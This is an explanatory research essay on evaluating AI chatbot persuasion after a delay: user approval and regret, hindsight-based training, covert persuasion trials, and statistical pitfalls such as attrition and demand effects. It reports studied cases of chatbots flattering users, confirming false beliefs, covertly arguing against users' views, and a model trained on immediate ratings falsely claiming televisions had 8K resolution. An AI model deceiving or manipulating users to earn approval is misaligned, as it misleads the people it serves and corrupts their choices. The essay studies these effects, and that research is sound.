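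Researchers could combine a deliberative poll with a persuasion experiment. They could randomly assign people to discuss a policy with a persuasive chatbot or a neutral one, send everyone to the same deliberative weekend, and ask at the end what they thought of the policy and of how the chatbot had treated them. The people who had been persuaded would then be judging how the chatbot persuaded them after hearing from both sides.

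If the two groups finished with the same opinions, the weekend might have undone the chatbot's influence, as it should for Daniel. Or the people who had a neutral chat might have learned the casualty figures that Ruth already knew and come to agree with her. Researchers could tell which had happened only by checking which group's opinions had changed.

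## Regret, hindsight and long-run effects among real users

A deliberative poll relies on people who never used the chatbot, but the chatbot's users also judge it, many within seconds by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Users choose their own topics and are not paid to take part, and some return to the same conversation to report what happened next.

### What users approve of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer site for Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could lead people to false beliefs ("reality distortion"), to value judgements that aren't really their own ("value judgement distortion"), or to actions that don't fit their values ("action distortion"). For example, a chatbot might confirm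 that someone's colleagues are spying on them, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write a break-up message that the user sends word for word.

A transcript seldom shows what someone values or what they do afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each distortion. They counted a distortion as "actualised" only if the user's own words contained signs of it, such as signs that they had acted on a false belief or regretted a message. To protect privacy, the researchers had language models do the labelling. The main model's ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four steps.

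The approval figures come from a second sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. In the table, "average" means the share of thumbs-up ratings across the whole sample.

| Distortion | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations where it was actualised | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Approval where it was actualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
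| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% | Above average | Well below average |

The second sample contained some actualised distortions of value judgements, so the table includes an approval result for them. The actualised cases also include some with only moderate potential, so dividing one column by another doesn't give a rate of harm.

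These shares are small but vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the distortions, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Reality distortion most commonly occurred when the chatbot agreed with something the user already suspected, often at the user's request. A persuasion experiment could easily miss this because it measures how far people move from their starting position, and these users were becoming more certain of theirs.

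Users gave higher approval to conversations with distorting potential across all the subjects. It is hard to know what they were approving of, because they rated whole conversations and nobody can tell how they would have rated a more careful reply. Someone in distress might press thumbs-up because the chatbot was kind, and might do the same if it had also told them, just as kindly, that their colleagues were probably not spying on them.

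### When regret defines the cases

Some of the drop in approval in the bottom two rows follows from how the cases were defined, because expressed regret was one of the markers used to identify them. A user who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up, and Sharma and colleagues explain the low ratings this way. People seem to like a script when the chatbot writes it and withdraw their approval once they have used it, but these ratings are weaker support for judging AI by later verdicts than they first appear.

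Suppose 1,000 people send a message a chatbot wrote for them, 900 are content with it, and 100 come back to complain. If only the complaints count as actualised distortion, approval in that category will be very low, although nine out of ten people were satisfied. Approval can also be overstated, because someone who regrets a message may never reopen the conversation, and their original thumbs-up remains on the record.

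For false beliefs, the markers have the opposite bias. The signs that a user had adopted one included statements like "you've opened my eyes" and "thank you for saving the day Claude", and people who write such things are likely to approve. The choice of markers therefore also explains part of the high approval in the top row, so comparing the two results can't show how regret differs between beliefs and actions.

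The transcripts are more informative than the ratings. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. Most still expressed belief rather than regret, even though the consequences included lost money and damaged relationships. In a similar group, people who had sent messages drafted or coached by the AI often regretted it at once. Some had seen the recipient reject or block them, a clear sign that the message had failed, whereas a person who believes in a plot can treat a friend's departure as further proof of it.

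A fairer study would define the action independently of how the person felt about it. Researchers could identify everyone who sent a chatbot-written message, then ask a random sample of them a month later what they thought of it. They would have to search for these people deliberately, because at the rates in the table, 10,000 randomly chosen conversations would include about five with an actualised false belief and two with an actualised distortion of action.

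High approval for distorting conversations would be most dangerous if developers trained models to maximize it. Sharma and colleagues tested one standard preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer, on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Selecting the replies it scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. This result is less alarming than the thumbs-up data suggest, but it also means training with such a preference model would do little to remove disempowering replies.

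### Ratings after the outcome

The people who regretted their messages had learned how the other person reacted, which the chatbot couldn't control. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*), around this kind of information.

One argument for delayed ratings is that people who rate advice immediately have to predict how well it will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. The chatbot can therefore earn a better rating either by giving better advice or by raising the person's hopes. If people rate the advice after learning the outcome, raising their hopes no longer helps.

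In an invented example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and is considering one that has only a 10% chance of having it. Buying a television with 8K is worth +1, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. An honest chatbot explains the odds, so the customer buys nothing. A misleading one convinces the customer that the chance is 95%.

| Chatbot | Value the customer expects | Average value of what happens |
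|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 |
| Misleading | (0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × −1) = +0.9 | (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × −1) = −0.8 |

Immediate ratings would favour the misleading chatbot and later ratings would favour the honest one.

Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes because waiting for real ones would be slow and letting people suffer bad ones would be unethical. One language model plays the customer and decides what to buy, and a simulator works out whether the purchase met the customer's needs. The evaluator gives a rating only after seeing the result. The simulator may make mistakes, but it has no access to what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve its score by distorting the simulation.

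In one experiment with simulated customers, some models were trained on immediate ratings and others on hindsight ratings. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of customers' choices fell, eventually below zero. One model trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The corresponding model trained on hindsight ratings truthfully said that none of the options had it.

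They then tested two of the trained models on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot about three products whose features were hidden, and decided whether to buy one. After rating the chatbot from 1 to 5, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The researchers scored a purchase as −1 if the product was unsuitable. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid £500 when a suitable product was available for £400 scored 0.8.

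| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The second rating passed a known-groups test, with a gap of more than a point between a chatbot that served people badly and one that served them fairly well. The first rating did not separate the two. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first impressions did not correlate significantly with how well they had chosen. The experiment used only ten shopping scenarios with answers written in advance, but the hindsight-trained model did consistently better across them.

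The second rating came minutes after the first, so the improvement came entirely from information rather than the passage of time. The subject of the information also mattered. Far fewer people changed their minds when Salvi and colleagues revealed which e-books a chatbot had promoted. The two studies differ in many ways, but learning that a television lacks the feature you needed is surely a better reason for regret than learning that someone wanted you to buy it.

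### Opinions without a visible outcome

Shoppers soon find out what they have bought, but Daniel's support for 20 mph limits has no comparable result, because his opinion alone doesn't determine whether his town adopts them. Even if the town does, and injuries fall from 12 to 9 the following year, chance, better weather or a new bypass may explain the fall. He would need figures from similar towns without the limits, which means reading road safety research instead of observing an outcome.

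The shopping study also assigned people their goals. Someone told to find an 8K television couldn't decide partway through that resolution didn't matter, and Liang and colleagues treat a person's preferences as fixed in their mathematics. But an AI can change those preferences. In Carroll and colleagues' example, an AI gives Bob a new interest in conspiracy theories, and he could see every consequence of that interest and still rate them all highly. Moral opinions raise the same difficulty. If a chatbot persuades someone that eating meat is wrong, no later event will show them whether that opinion is right.

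Simulation doesn't solve this. To show Daniel a future with 20 mph limits, a simulator needs assumptions about how many injuries the limits prevent and how many minutes they add to a bus journey, and these are the estimates people disagree about. If the chatbot and the simulator share a mistaken assumption, the simulated future will confirm the chatbot's argument. Keeping the two separate removes the chatbot's incentive to deceive but can't correct an error they share.

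Even when the outcome is a matter of fact, hindsight can also be one-sided, because people may see only the results of the choice they made. In the shopping experiment, people who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly put off a suitable television had no reason to be dissatisfied. Similarly, someone a chatbot talks out of applying for a job rarely finds out that they would have got it.

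Training on hindsight ratings might still improve political conversations indirectly, by teaching models to be honest in cases where someone can check their claims. After this training on shopping alone, one model's average score on a set of tests for made-up information improved from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. The hindsight model also did better on privacy and slightly better on sycophancy. None of these tests involved persuading anyone, so they don't show whether the model would stay honest when told to argue for one side.

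### Personal advice, weeks later

Advice about someone's own life falls between shopping and politics, because people can act on it and notice some of the results but can't see what would have happened otherwise. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked with it about their hobbies. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

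At follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% reported following the advice. But people do seem to consider the quality of advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when it was badly justified.

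The advice brought no lasting benefit compared with talking about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of wellbeing than the control group, who had talked about hobbies. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so this doesn't establish that the conversations were useless.

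In the follow-up, participants also answered a question close to a judgment in hindsight: "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" The two groups' average answers were indistinguishable. People who had followed the chatbot's suggestions rated them about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, and this gap was almost the same for personal advice (1.00) as for hobbies (0.98). Perhaps acting on any suggestion makes people feel better, or people who have made an effort like to think it was worthwhile. They may also have guessed that the researchers hoped for positive answers.

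An endorsement survey therefore needs its own control group, such as people who chatted about gardening. Only the difference between the two groups' answers could be evidence about the persuasion. If 70% of people who talked to a persuasive chatbot say weeks later that they are glad they did, and 70% of the gardening group say the same, the survey provides no such evidence.

Answers to the question did differ in one comparison. Participants whose chatbots had access to their personal details and earlier answers followed the advice slightly more often than the others (77.7% against 73.6%), had slightly higher wellbeing at the follow-up, and gave somewhat more credit to the advice they had followed. Here the later verdict agreed with an independent measure, although both came from the same people's answers and the differences were small.

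The trial couldn't test whether people come to regret bad advice, because a filter blocked any reply it judged harmful, though this affected only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages. An exploratory analysis found that people more often followed advice from conversations in which the chatbot flattered them or sought their approval. Luettgau and colleagues didn't assign the flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause. It would be worth testing whether flattered people also give more favourable ratings afterwards.

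People can also enjoy conversations with a chatbot without benefiting from them over time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long trial of chatbots that either sought or avoided a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking chatbots made people feel better in the moment, by 2.53 percentage points, but this advantage shrank with repeated use, and their psychological and social health did not improve.

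Following people who already use such products is harder. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with AI characters, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing about a year later. The users had chosen how much companionship to seek, so unhappiness may partly explain their use. Only 439 of them answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. Stopping may reflect a negative judgment of the chatbots, but people also stop because they are busy.

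### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that tried to change people's politics during ordinary chatbot use, which none of the studies above did. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

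| Kind of persuasion | Change in attitude | Change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Covert, over eight weeks | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is so small that it could easily be due to chance. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and chance alone would typically make two such groups differ by about 0.04 standard deviations, before any adjustment for people's starting views.

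The open conversation had the advantage of coming last, while some covert arguments may have been weeks old. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, well under half of a conversation's effect remained after a month. But the tenfold difference probably has more to do with opportunity, because the covert chatbot had to wait for people to mention the policy, and most people don't often ask chatbots about economics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

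The result fits with Tadepalli's argument a week earlier, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. However, nobody would notice a one-point shift without a control group, and one point can decide a close election. The covert chatbot might also have done better on a subject that users raise every day, such as whether to leave their partner.

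The abstract reports the changes in attitude, but not whether participants noticed the slant or were asked what they thought of it. Laboratory studies of slanted writing assistants suggest that many wouldn't have noticed.

An effect this small would leave an endorsement survey with very few changed minds to ask about, since one percentage point of 1,050 people is about ten. Other people would give a different answer after eight weeks for ordinary reasons, such as reading the news or misreading the question. Suppose 10% of each group (105 people) did so, and 80% of them were happy with their new answer. If only half of the ten people persuaded by the chatbot were happy with theirs, approval among everyone who had changed would be 77% in the covert group and 80% in the control group. An experiment of this size couldn't detect that difference, and researchers couldn't tell which ten people to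 interview.

They could still ask all 1,050 people whether they objected to how the chatbot had treated them, because a hidden attempt to change someone's mind can be wrong even if it fails. They would first need to tell the users what the chatbot had been doing, but it would be best to reveal how little it had achieved only after asking, since people may forgive a failed attempt more readily than a successful one.

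## Confounds that affect every delayed measure

A more persuasive covert chatbot would have changed more minds for researchers to ask about, but they still couldn't have told whose minds it had changed. Waiting longer, presenting counterarguments or disclosing the chatbot's aim doesn't solve this problem, because it comes from how experiments work.

### Which people the chatbot persuaded

The effect of a conversation on one person is the difference between two ratings:

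effect on Daniel = his rating after the persuasive conversation − the rating he would have given after a neutral one

Daniel gave a rating of 50, but nobody can observe the rating he would have given if he had chatted about his holidays instead. His starting rating of 40 is a reasonable guess, but he might have said 45. Random assignment gets around this by comparing group averages, which don't show who moved or how far. The average effect would be 10 points if everyone moved by 10, but also if one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

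Researchers who want verdicts from people who changed their minds tend to pick people whose ratings changed. In the published peer review of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee asked Lin and colleagues for a separate analysis of people who had switched candidates. But some of these people would have switched anyway. In the Swedish choice blindness experiments, up to 17% of the unaltered answers crossed the midpoint. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy studies, initial opponents who read flip cards changed sides about two-thirds as often as those who talked with the AI. If the AI persuaded everyone the cards would have persuaded, about two-thirds of the people who switched after talking with it would have switched after reading the cards instead.

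Some of the change between surveys is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be closer to average the next time. Someone whose settled view is 45 might answer 40 on one occasion and 50 on another, which looks like a 10-point change of mind. Researchers who select the people with the largest increases will select many whose first answer was too low by chance, or whose second was too high. Those people's answers will tend to fall in a third, follow-up survey, which can look like regret.

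Researchers can use a control group to estimate how the persuaded people answered without identifying which people were persuaded. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 people, and everyone whose rating rose by at least 10 points says whether they approve of the change.

| Group | Rose by at least 10 points | Approve of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chatbot | 270 | 216 (80%) |
| Neutral chatbot | 150 | 126 (84%) |

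The persuasive chatbot's group has 120 more people whose ratings rose and 90 more who approve than the other group, so the estimated approval rate among people it persuaded is 90 out of 120, or 75%. This estimate assumes that the chatbot didn't prevent any rating from rising that would otherwise have risen, and that people whose ratings would have risen anyway approve at the same rate in both groups. Even if both assumptions hold and the counts of 270 and 150 are exact, the 95% interval from chance error is roughly 62% to 88%.

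### Asking people how much they changed

Researchers could try to avoid this calculation by asking people whether the chatbot changed their minds. Pollsters often ask such questions, but the answers can be very misleading. In 2017, a polling firm asked 575 registered voters in Alabama how allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the US Senate, had affected their support for him. About 29% said the allegations made them more likely to support him.

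Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, suggest that these voters meant they supported Moore anyway. This is response substitution, in which people use one question to answer another they would rather answer. Graham and Coppock used randomised experiments to compare two kinds of question. One asked people directly whether a piece of information had made them more or less supportive. The other, the counterfactual format, asked for their opinion and then what it would have been if they had, or hadn't, known the information.

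One test concerned Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. The bottom two rows show changes in support on a seven-point scale.

| Method | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 87% say "less likely" to support him | 57% say no change |
| Counterfactual question | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| Randomised experiment | +0.02 | −2.01 |

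The experiment showed that Cornish had lost support among Republicans, not mainly among Democrats as the direct question had suggested. Few Democrats would have voted for him in the first place. In 20 comparisons, covering ten pieces of information for each party, the direct question got the direction of the effect wrong 12 times and the counterfactual question three times. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrects two misstated numbers but leaves the article's conclusions unchanged.

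Follow-up surveys should therefore ask something like "How would you rate 20 mph limits today if you had never had that conversation?" The answer is still only the person's belief about the effect, as Graham and Coppock stress, and in six of the 20 comparisons that belief differed significantly from the experimental result. Their participants were considering a single fact they had just read. Imagining the past ten months without a 14-minute conversation is harder, especially since people tend to misremember their earlier opinions.

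The order of the questions also affects the answers. When Graham and Coppock let people state their opinion before asking whether it had changed, the share who reported any change fell by 10 percentage points. A survey about Daniel's chatbot should let him say what he thinks of speed limits before asking about the chatbot. Otherwise, he may say he approves of how the chatbot treated him because he likes the policy.

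### What 80% approval means

In another invented example, researchers invite back everyone who talked with either a persuasive or a neutral chatbot and ask whether, on reflection, they endorse their current view of 20 mph speed limits.

| Group | Answered the follow-up | Endorse their current view |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chatbot | 700 | 560 (80%) |
| Neutral chatbot | 800 | 624 (78%) |

Most of the 80% reflects people's general approval of whatever they currently believe. The chatbot accounts for two percentage points at most, and the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 6.

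Researchers could reasonably conclude that the conversation didn't make this group as a whole much less content with its opinions, but they couldn't conclude the same about the people it persuaded. Suppose the chatbot changed the minds of a quarter of its group and didn't affect the others' answers. Any effect on the persuaded people would then be four times as large as the difference between the groups. If 78% of them would have endorsed their view without the chatbot, the share who endorse their new one could be from about 70% to 100%.

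Researchers also couldn't conclude that the chatbot had persuaded people fairly, because people have no reason to doubt an opinion based on a lie they haven't discovered. A much lower figure, such as 60%, would be a warning sign, though honest evidence can also leave people less sure of their views.

The right baseline depends on what researchers want to know. A comparison group that had a neutral chat accounts for people who would complain about any chatbot. To find out whether a chatbot is worse than an acceptable persuader, researchers need a group that talked with one, such as a person or an AI that argued openly and accurately for the same policy. Only this second group accounts for people who resent any attempt to change their minds.

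### People who don't come back

In the example, 70% of people answered the follow-up after talking with the persuasive chatbot, compared with 80% after a neutral chat. This difference in dropout between groups is called differential attrition. It can undo the benefit of random assignment, because the people who remain in one group may no longer resemble those in the other. Approval questions are especially vulnerable, since someone who felt manipulated has a good reason to ignore another invitation from the same researchers.

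Researchers can reweight the answers so that the people who return resemble everyone who started. They use characteristics recorded before the conversation, such as age and initial opinion, to estimate each person's chance of returning, then weight each returning person's answer by one divided by that chance. If half of younger people and 80% of older people return, each returning younger person's answer gets a weight of 2 and each returning older person's answer gets a weight of 1.25.

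*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes this correction in an experiment where some people talked with a chatbot representing the opposing political party. Of the 1,104 people invited back after a week, 924 returned. The return rate was somewhat lower among those who had talked with the opposing party's chatbot. People who returned were 41 years old on average, compared with 36 for those who didn't. The study had found no significant effect after a week, and reweighting barely changed the estimate, so the measured differences between people who returned and people who didn't don't explain the lack of a significant effect. But reweighting can correct only for characteristics that researchers recorded. If Daniel ignores the invitation because he has discovered that the trial never happened, his original questionnaire wouldn't show it.

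Another approach is to make a pessimistic assumption about the missing participants. About 16% of participants didn't return for the election follow-up by Lin and colleagues. When the researchers assumed that they had all gone back to their original candidate preferences, the estimated share of the change that lasted fell from 34% to 25%. This assumption is strict but not quite the worst case, since some of the missing participants might have moved against the chatbot's candidate.

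Researchers can't replace a missing approval rating with one from before the conversation, because people can't approve or disapprove of a conversation they haven't had. Researchers can only calculate a range by assuming first that everyone missing disapproves, then that everyone missing approves. If 16% of people are missing and 80% of the rest approve, the true figure could be anywhere from 67% to 83%.

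Comparing two groups allows a narrower range, using a method that the economist David Lee published in 2009. In the example, each group started with 1,000 people, so an extra 100 people returned after the neutral chat. Lee's method assumes that these 100 correspond to people who would have dropped out if they had talked with the persuasive chatbot. Nobody knows which 100 they are, so researchers remove the 100 whose absence would change the comparison most in one direction, then do the same in the other direction:

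remove 100 people who endorse their view: 524 ÷ 700 = 75%, so the persuasive chatbot is 5 points ahead

remove 100 people who don't: 624 ÷ 700 = 89%, so the persuasive chatbot is 9 points behind

Dropout alone has turned a difference of two points into a range from −9 to 5, and chance error would widen it further.

The range also depends on an assumption called monotonicity. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) explains that one of the two conditions may make people more likely to respond, but it can't make some people more likely to respond and others less likely. A persuasive chatbot could easily violate this assumption by offending some people and interesting others who would have found a neutral chat dull. Even when the assumption holds, the range describes only people who would have responded in either condition. It excludes anyone so annoyed by the persuasive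 chatbot that they refused to return, and researchers may need those people's verdicts most.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) shows how much a modest difference in dropout can matter. In its two experiments, an AI argued against the idea of a cover-up, while comparison groups had an unrelated conversation or received a list of information. The table gives the immediate change in belief relative to each comparison group.

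| Experiment and comparison | Share trimmed | Estimate | Range from dropout | Range including chance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, irrelevant conversation | 8.1% | −10.3 | −14.6 to −7.3 | −20.6 to −1.2 |
| First, information list | 10.2% | −8.0 | −13.2 to −4.0 | −19.3 to 2.3 |
| Second, irrelevant conversation | 0.7% | −7.5 | −7.9 to −7.1 | −12.0 to −2.9 |
| Second, information list | 2.4% | −6.2 | −7.6 to −5.3 | −11.7 to −1.3 |

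Trimming about a tenth of one group made one of the four results compatible with no effect. Larger gaps can leave the direction of an effect uncertain. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, the researchers trimmed 29% of the control group, and a result of 0.77 on one task became a range from −1.58 to 1.90.

Hackenburg and colleagues used reweighting and bounds in their follow-up of AI and expert persuaders. In the political experiments, the return rate didn't differ between people who had talked with an AI and those who had talked with a human, and the AI's lead remained after both corrections. Between 3.5% and 5.0% of people left the original sessions before giving a final rating. In two of the four experiments, people were less likely to leave after talking with the persuasive AI or the neutral chatbot than after talking with a human.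 The AI's lead remained after correcting for this difference with Lee's method.

These checks support the AI's lead over humans better than its lasting effect of 1.9 points, which was measured against the neutral chatbot. The interval for that effect starts at 0.4, so even a small bias from dropout could matter. Dropout can also bias a comparison when return rates are equal. If the AI drives away people who disliked its arguments and human persuaders drive away people who found them slow, the remaining groups can differ even though the rates match, and Lee's method will trim nobody.

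The best protection is to lose few people, and to lose them at similar rates across groups. Researchers can invite every group with the same wording and payment, without mentioning the chatbot. They should also publish a diagram showing how many people left each group at each stage, as another referee asked Lin and colleagues to do.

### Events during the delay

Between the conversation and the follow-up, a child might be hurt on a local road, or a government might change its policy on speed limits. With random assignment, such events affect both groups about equally, so they can't by themselves create a difference between the groups. But they can distort a comparison of people's later ratings with their earlier ones, which is why the ten-month results of America in One Room looked weaker once researchers took the control group into account.

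Events can also change the size of an effect. If a terrible accident persuades nearly everyone to support 20 mph limits, the gap between the groups will close even though nobody has rejected what the chatbot told them. Researchers can reduce this risk by starting conversations on different dates, so that a news story doesn't fall at the same point in everyone's delay. They can also randomly assign how long each person waits. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone for the follow-up in the same month, so people from their first two experiments had typically waited about twice as long as people from the third. Any difference between these groups could come from the length of the delay, the season of the original conversation or other differences between the experiments.

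People's own conversations are harder to classify. If Ruth's chatbot prompted her to look up the casualty figures and discuss them with a neighbour, her later opinion is still partly an effect of the chatbot. A control group doesn't remove this influence, and it shouldn't, because the influence is real. But her verdict then also covers the neighbour's arguments. A few questions about what people have since read and whom they have talked to would help researchers interpret the answers. Researchers can't just exclude everyone who looked into the subject, though, because the chatbot may have affected who did.

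### Answers that depend on being asked

Each survey can influence the next one. People who rate a policy may start noticing news about it, and people who remember their rating may repeat it to seem consistent. If a chatbot moves Daniel's rating from 45 to 50, he may say 50 again a week later even though his opinion has drifted back to 45. This would make the chatbot's effect look more durable than it is.

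The best evidence suggests that giving an initial rating doesn't hold people back from changing their minds. In 2021, Scott Clifford, Geoffrey Sheagley and Spencer Piston reported six studies that compared experiments with and without a rating before the treatment, and the two designs mostly produced the same effects. Repeated conversations also don't seem to explain the AI's lead over humans in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Most participants had several conversations, but the lead was already present in the first. The researchers also avoided asking people whether they thought their partner was an AI, because the question might have affected later conversations.

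Less evidence exists on whether rating an opinion just after a conversation makes a new opinion last. Researchers could test this by skipping that rating for a random half of participants. If the delayed effect is the same in both halves, the rating didn't cause it. Approval questions need a similar precaution. Someone who says after a week that they are happy with how a chatbot treated them may feel awkward about objecting after three months, so it is better to assign each person a single follow-up date than to ask everyone repeatedly.

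Participants may also try to give the answers they think researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson tested this in 2019 by repeating five political survey experiments with more than 12,000 people and telling some of them what the researchers expected to find. The information didn't change the results, and even paying people to confirm the expectation had no consistent effect. Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth found in 2018 that hints about the expected result shifted behaviour in 11 standard tasks by about 0.13 standard deviations on average. If ratings of a policy have a standard deviation of 25 points, this modest shift comes to about 3 points, more than the AI's remaining effect after ten months.

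A lasting change in attitude is some evidence that participants weren't just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Lasting approval of the conversation isn't, because people can guess the hoped-for answer afresh each time they read the question. They may think the researchers hope for approval if asked "Are you glad you had the conversation?" and for objection if asked "Do you object to how the chatbot deceived you?" To measure this effect with De Quidt and colleagues' method, researchers could tell a random third of participants that they expect most people to approve, another third that they expect most to object, and the rest nothing. If the first two groups give similar answers, guesses about the researchers' hopes are unlikely to matter much. It would also help if an organisation other than the chatbot's developer ran the survey and placed the question among others on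 unrelated subjects.

### Checking the question against known cases

A study could handle all of these problems and still use a question that can't detect manipulation. Before relying on people's later verdicts, researchers need a known-groups test. They would randomly assign people to one of two chatbots that argue for the same policy, one with accurate evidence and the other with fabricated evidence, and later ask both groups, "Do you have any complaint about how the chatbot tried to persuade you?" Both chatbots should state which side they are on. If the accurate one hid its aim, people might have a fair complaint about it, and its group would no longer be a clear case of acceptable persuasion.

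Two figures summarise the result. Sensitivity is the share of people in the fabricated-evidence group who complain, and specificity is the share of people in the accurate-evidence group who don't. In an invented example:

| Evidence | Complain | Don't complain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Accurate | 30 | 170 | 200 |

sensitivity = 120 ÷ 200 = 60%

specificity = 170 ÷ 200 = 85%

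Sensitivity and specificity mean little separately. If 60% of people complained whichever chatbot they had talked to, sensitivity would still be 60%, but specificity would be 40%, and the question would not help identify which chatbots had fabricated. A complaint is evidence of fabrication only if the two figures add up to more than 100%.

Even the better result in the table would be a poor guide to individual conversations. Suppose a chatbot in ordinary use fabricates evidence for 100 of every 1,000 people. About 60 of those 100 would complain, but so would 135 of the other 900. Fewer than a third of the complaints would therefore come from people it had deceived. The question is much better for comparing chatbots. If 60% of one chatbot's users complain and 15% of another's do, surveying 50 users of each would almost certainly reveal the difference. Researchers also don't need to know which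 individuals the chatbots persuaded, because they assigned the kind of evidence themselves.

Researchers need to decide what participants learn before they answer. If researchers tell only the deceived group about false claims, the announcement alone could produce the complaints. Both groups should receive a fact-check in the same format, which for the accurate chatbot would confirm its claims, and a random part of each group should receive none. Comparing people who received a fact-check with those who didn't would show how much people can detect for themselves and how much they are repeating what the fact-checker told them. A question that works for fabricated evidence might fail for flattery or for true but misleading facts, so each needs its own test.

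No published study appears to have asked people an endorsement question after a delay and compared the answers of those persuaded by accurate arguments with the answers of those persuaded by fabricated ones. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues came close but had no delay, and Costello and colleagues measured what people believed after a correction, not whether they accepted how the AI had persuaded them. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people failed to sense false claims, which suggests that the question's sensitivity would be low without a fact-check. But those researchers didn't assign accuracy at random and asked their questions right after the conversation, so the sensitivity of a delayed question remains unknown.

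## What delayed evaluation costs in people, time and ethics

Researchers could run the missing test in a few days if they asked their question right after the conversation. Waiting requires a much larger study, and developers may have replaced the chatbot by the time the results are ready. Waiting can also leave participants with false beliefs that the researchers gave them.

### How many people a faded effect needs

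Suppose n people talk with a persuasive chatbot and another n have a neutral chat. Their final ratings vary even among people who started at the same place, and σ is the standard deviation of that leftover variation. Chance makes the difference between the two groups' averages vary from study to study, with a standard error of:

standard error = σ × √(2 ÷ n)

Researchers usually call an effect significant at the 5% level if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect, δ, were exactly that large, about half of all studies would miss it by bad luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, which researchers call 80% power, δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives:

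n = 2 × 2.80² × σ² ÷ δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² ÷ δ²

If the standard deviation is 15 points, detecting the 12.9-point immediate effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found takes about 22 people per group. Detecting the 1.9 points that remained months later takes about 980. If only half the participants return, researchers must recruit about 1,960 per group.

Because the formula squares the effect, the number of people needed grows with the inverse square of the retention share:

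n for the delayed effect = n for the immediate effect ÷ (retention share)²

| Share of the 12.9 points remaining | Effect to detect | People needed per group | Recruits per group if half return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.9 | 22 | 44 |
| Half | 6.5 | 85 | 170 |
| A third | 4.3 | 192 | 384 |
| About a seventh | 1.9 | 980 | 1,960 |
| A tenth | 1.3 | 2,123 | 4,246 |

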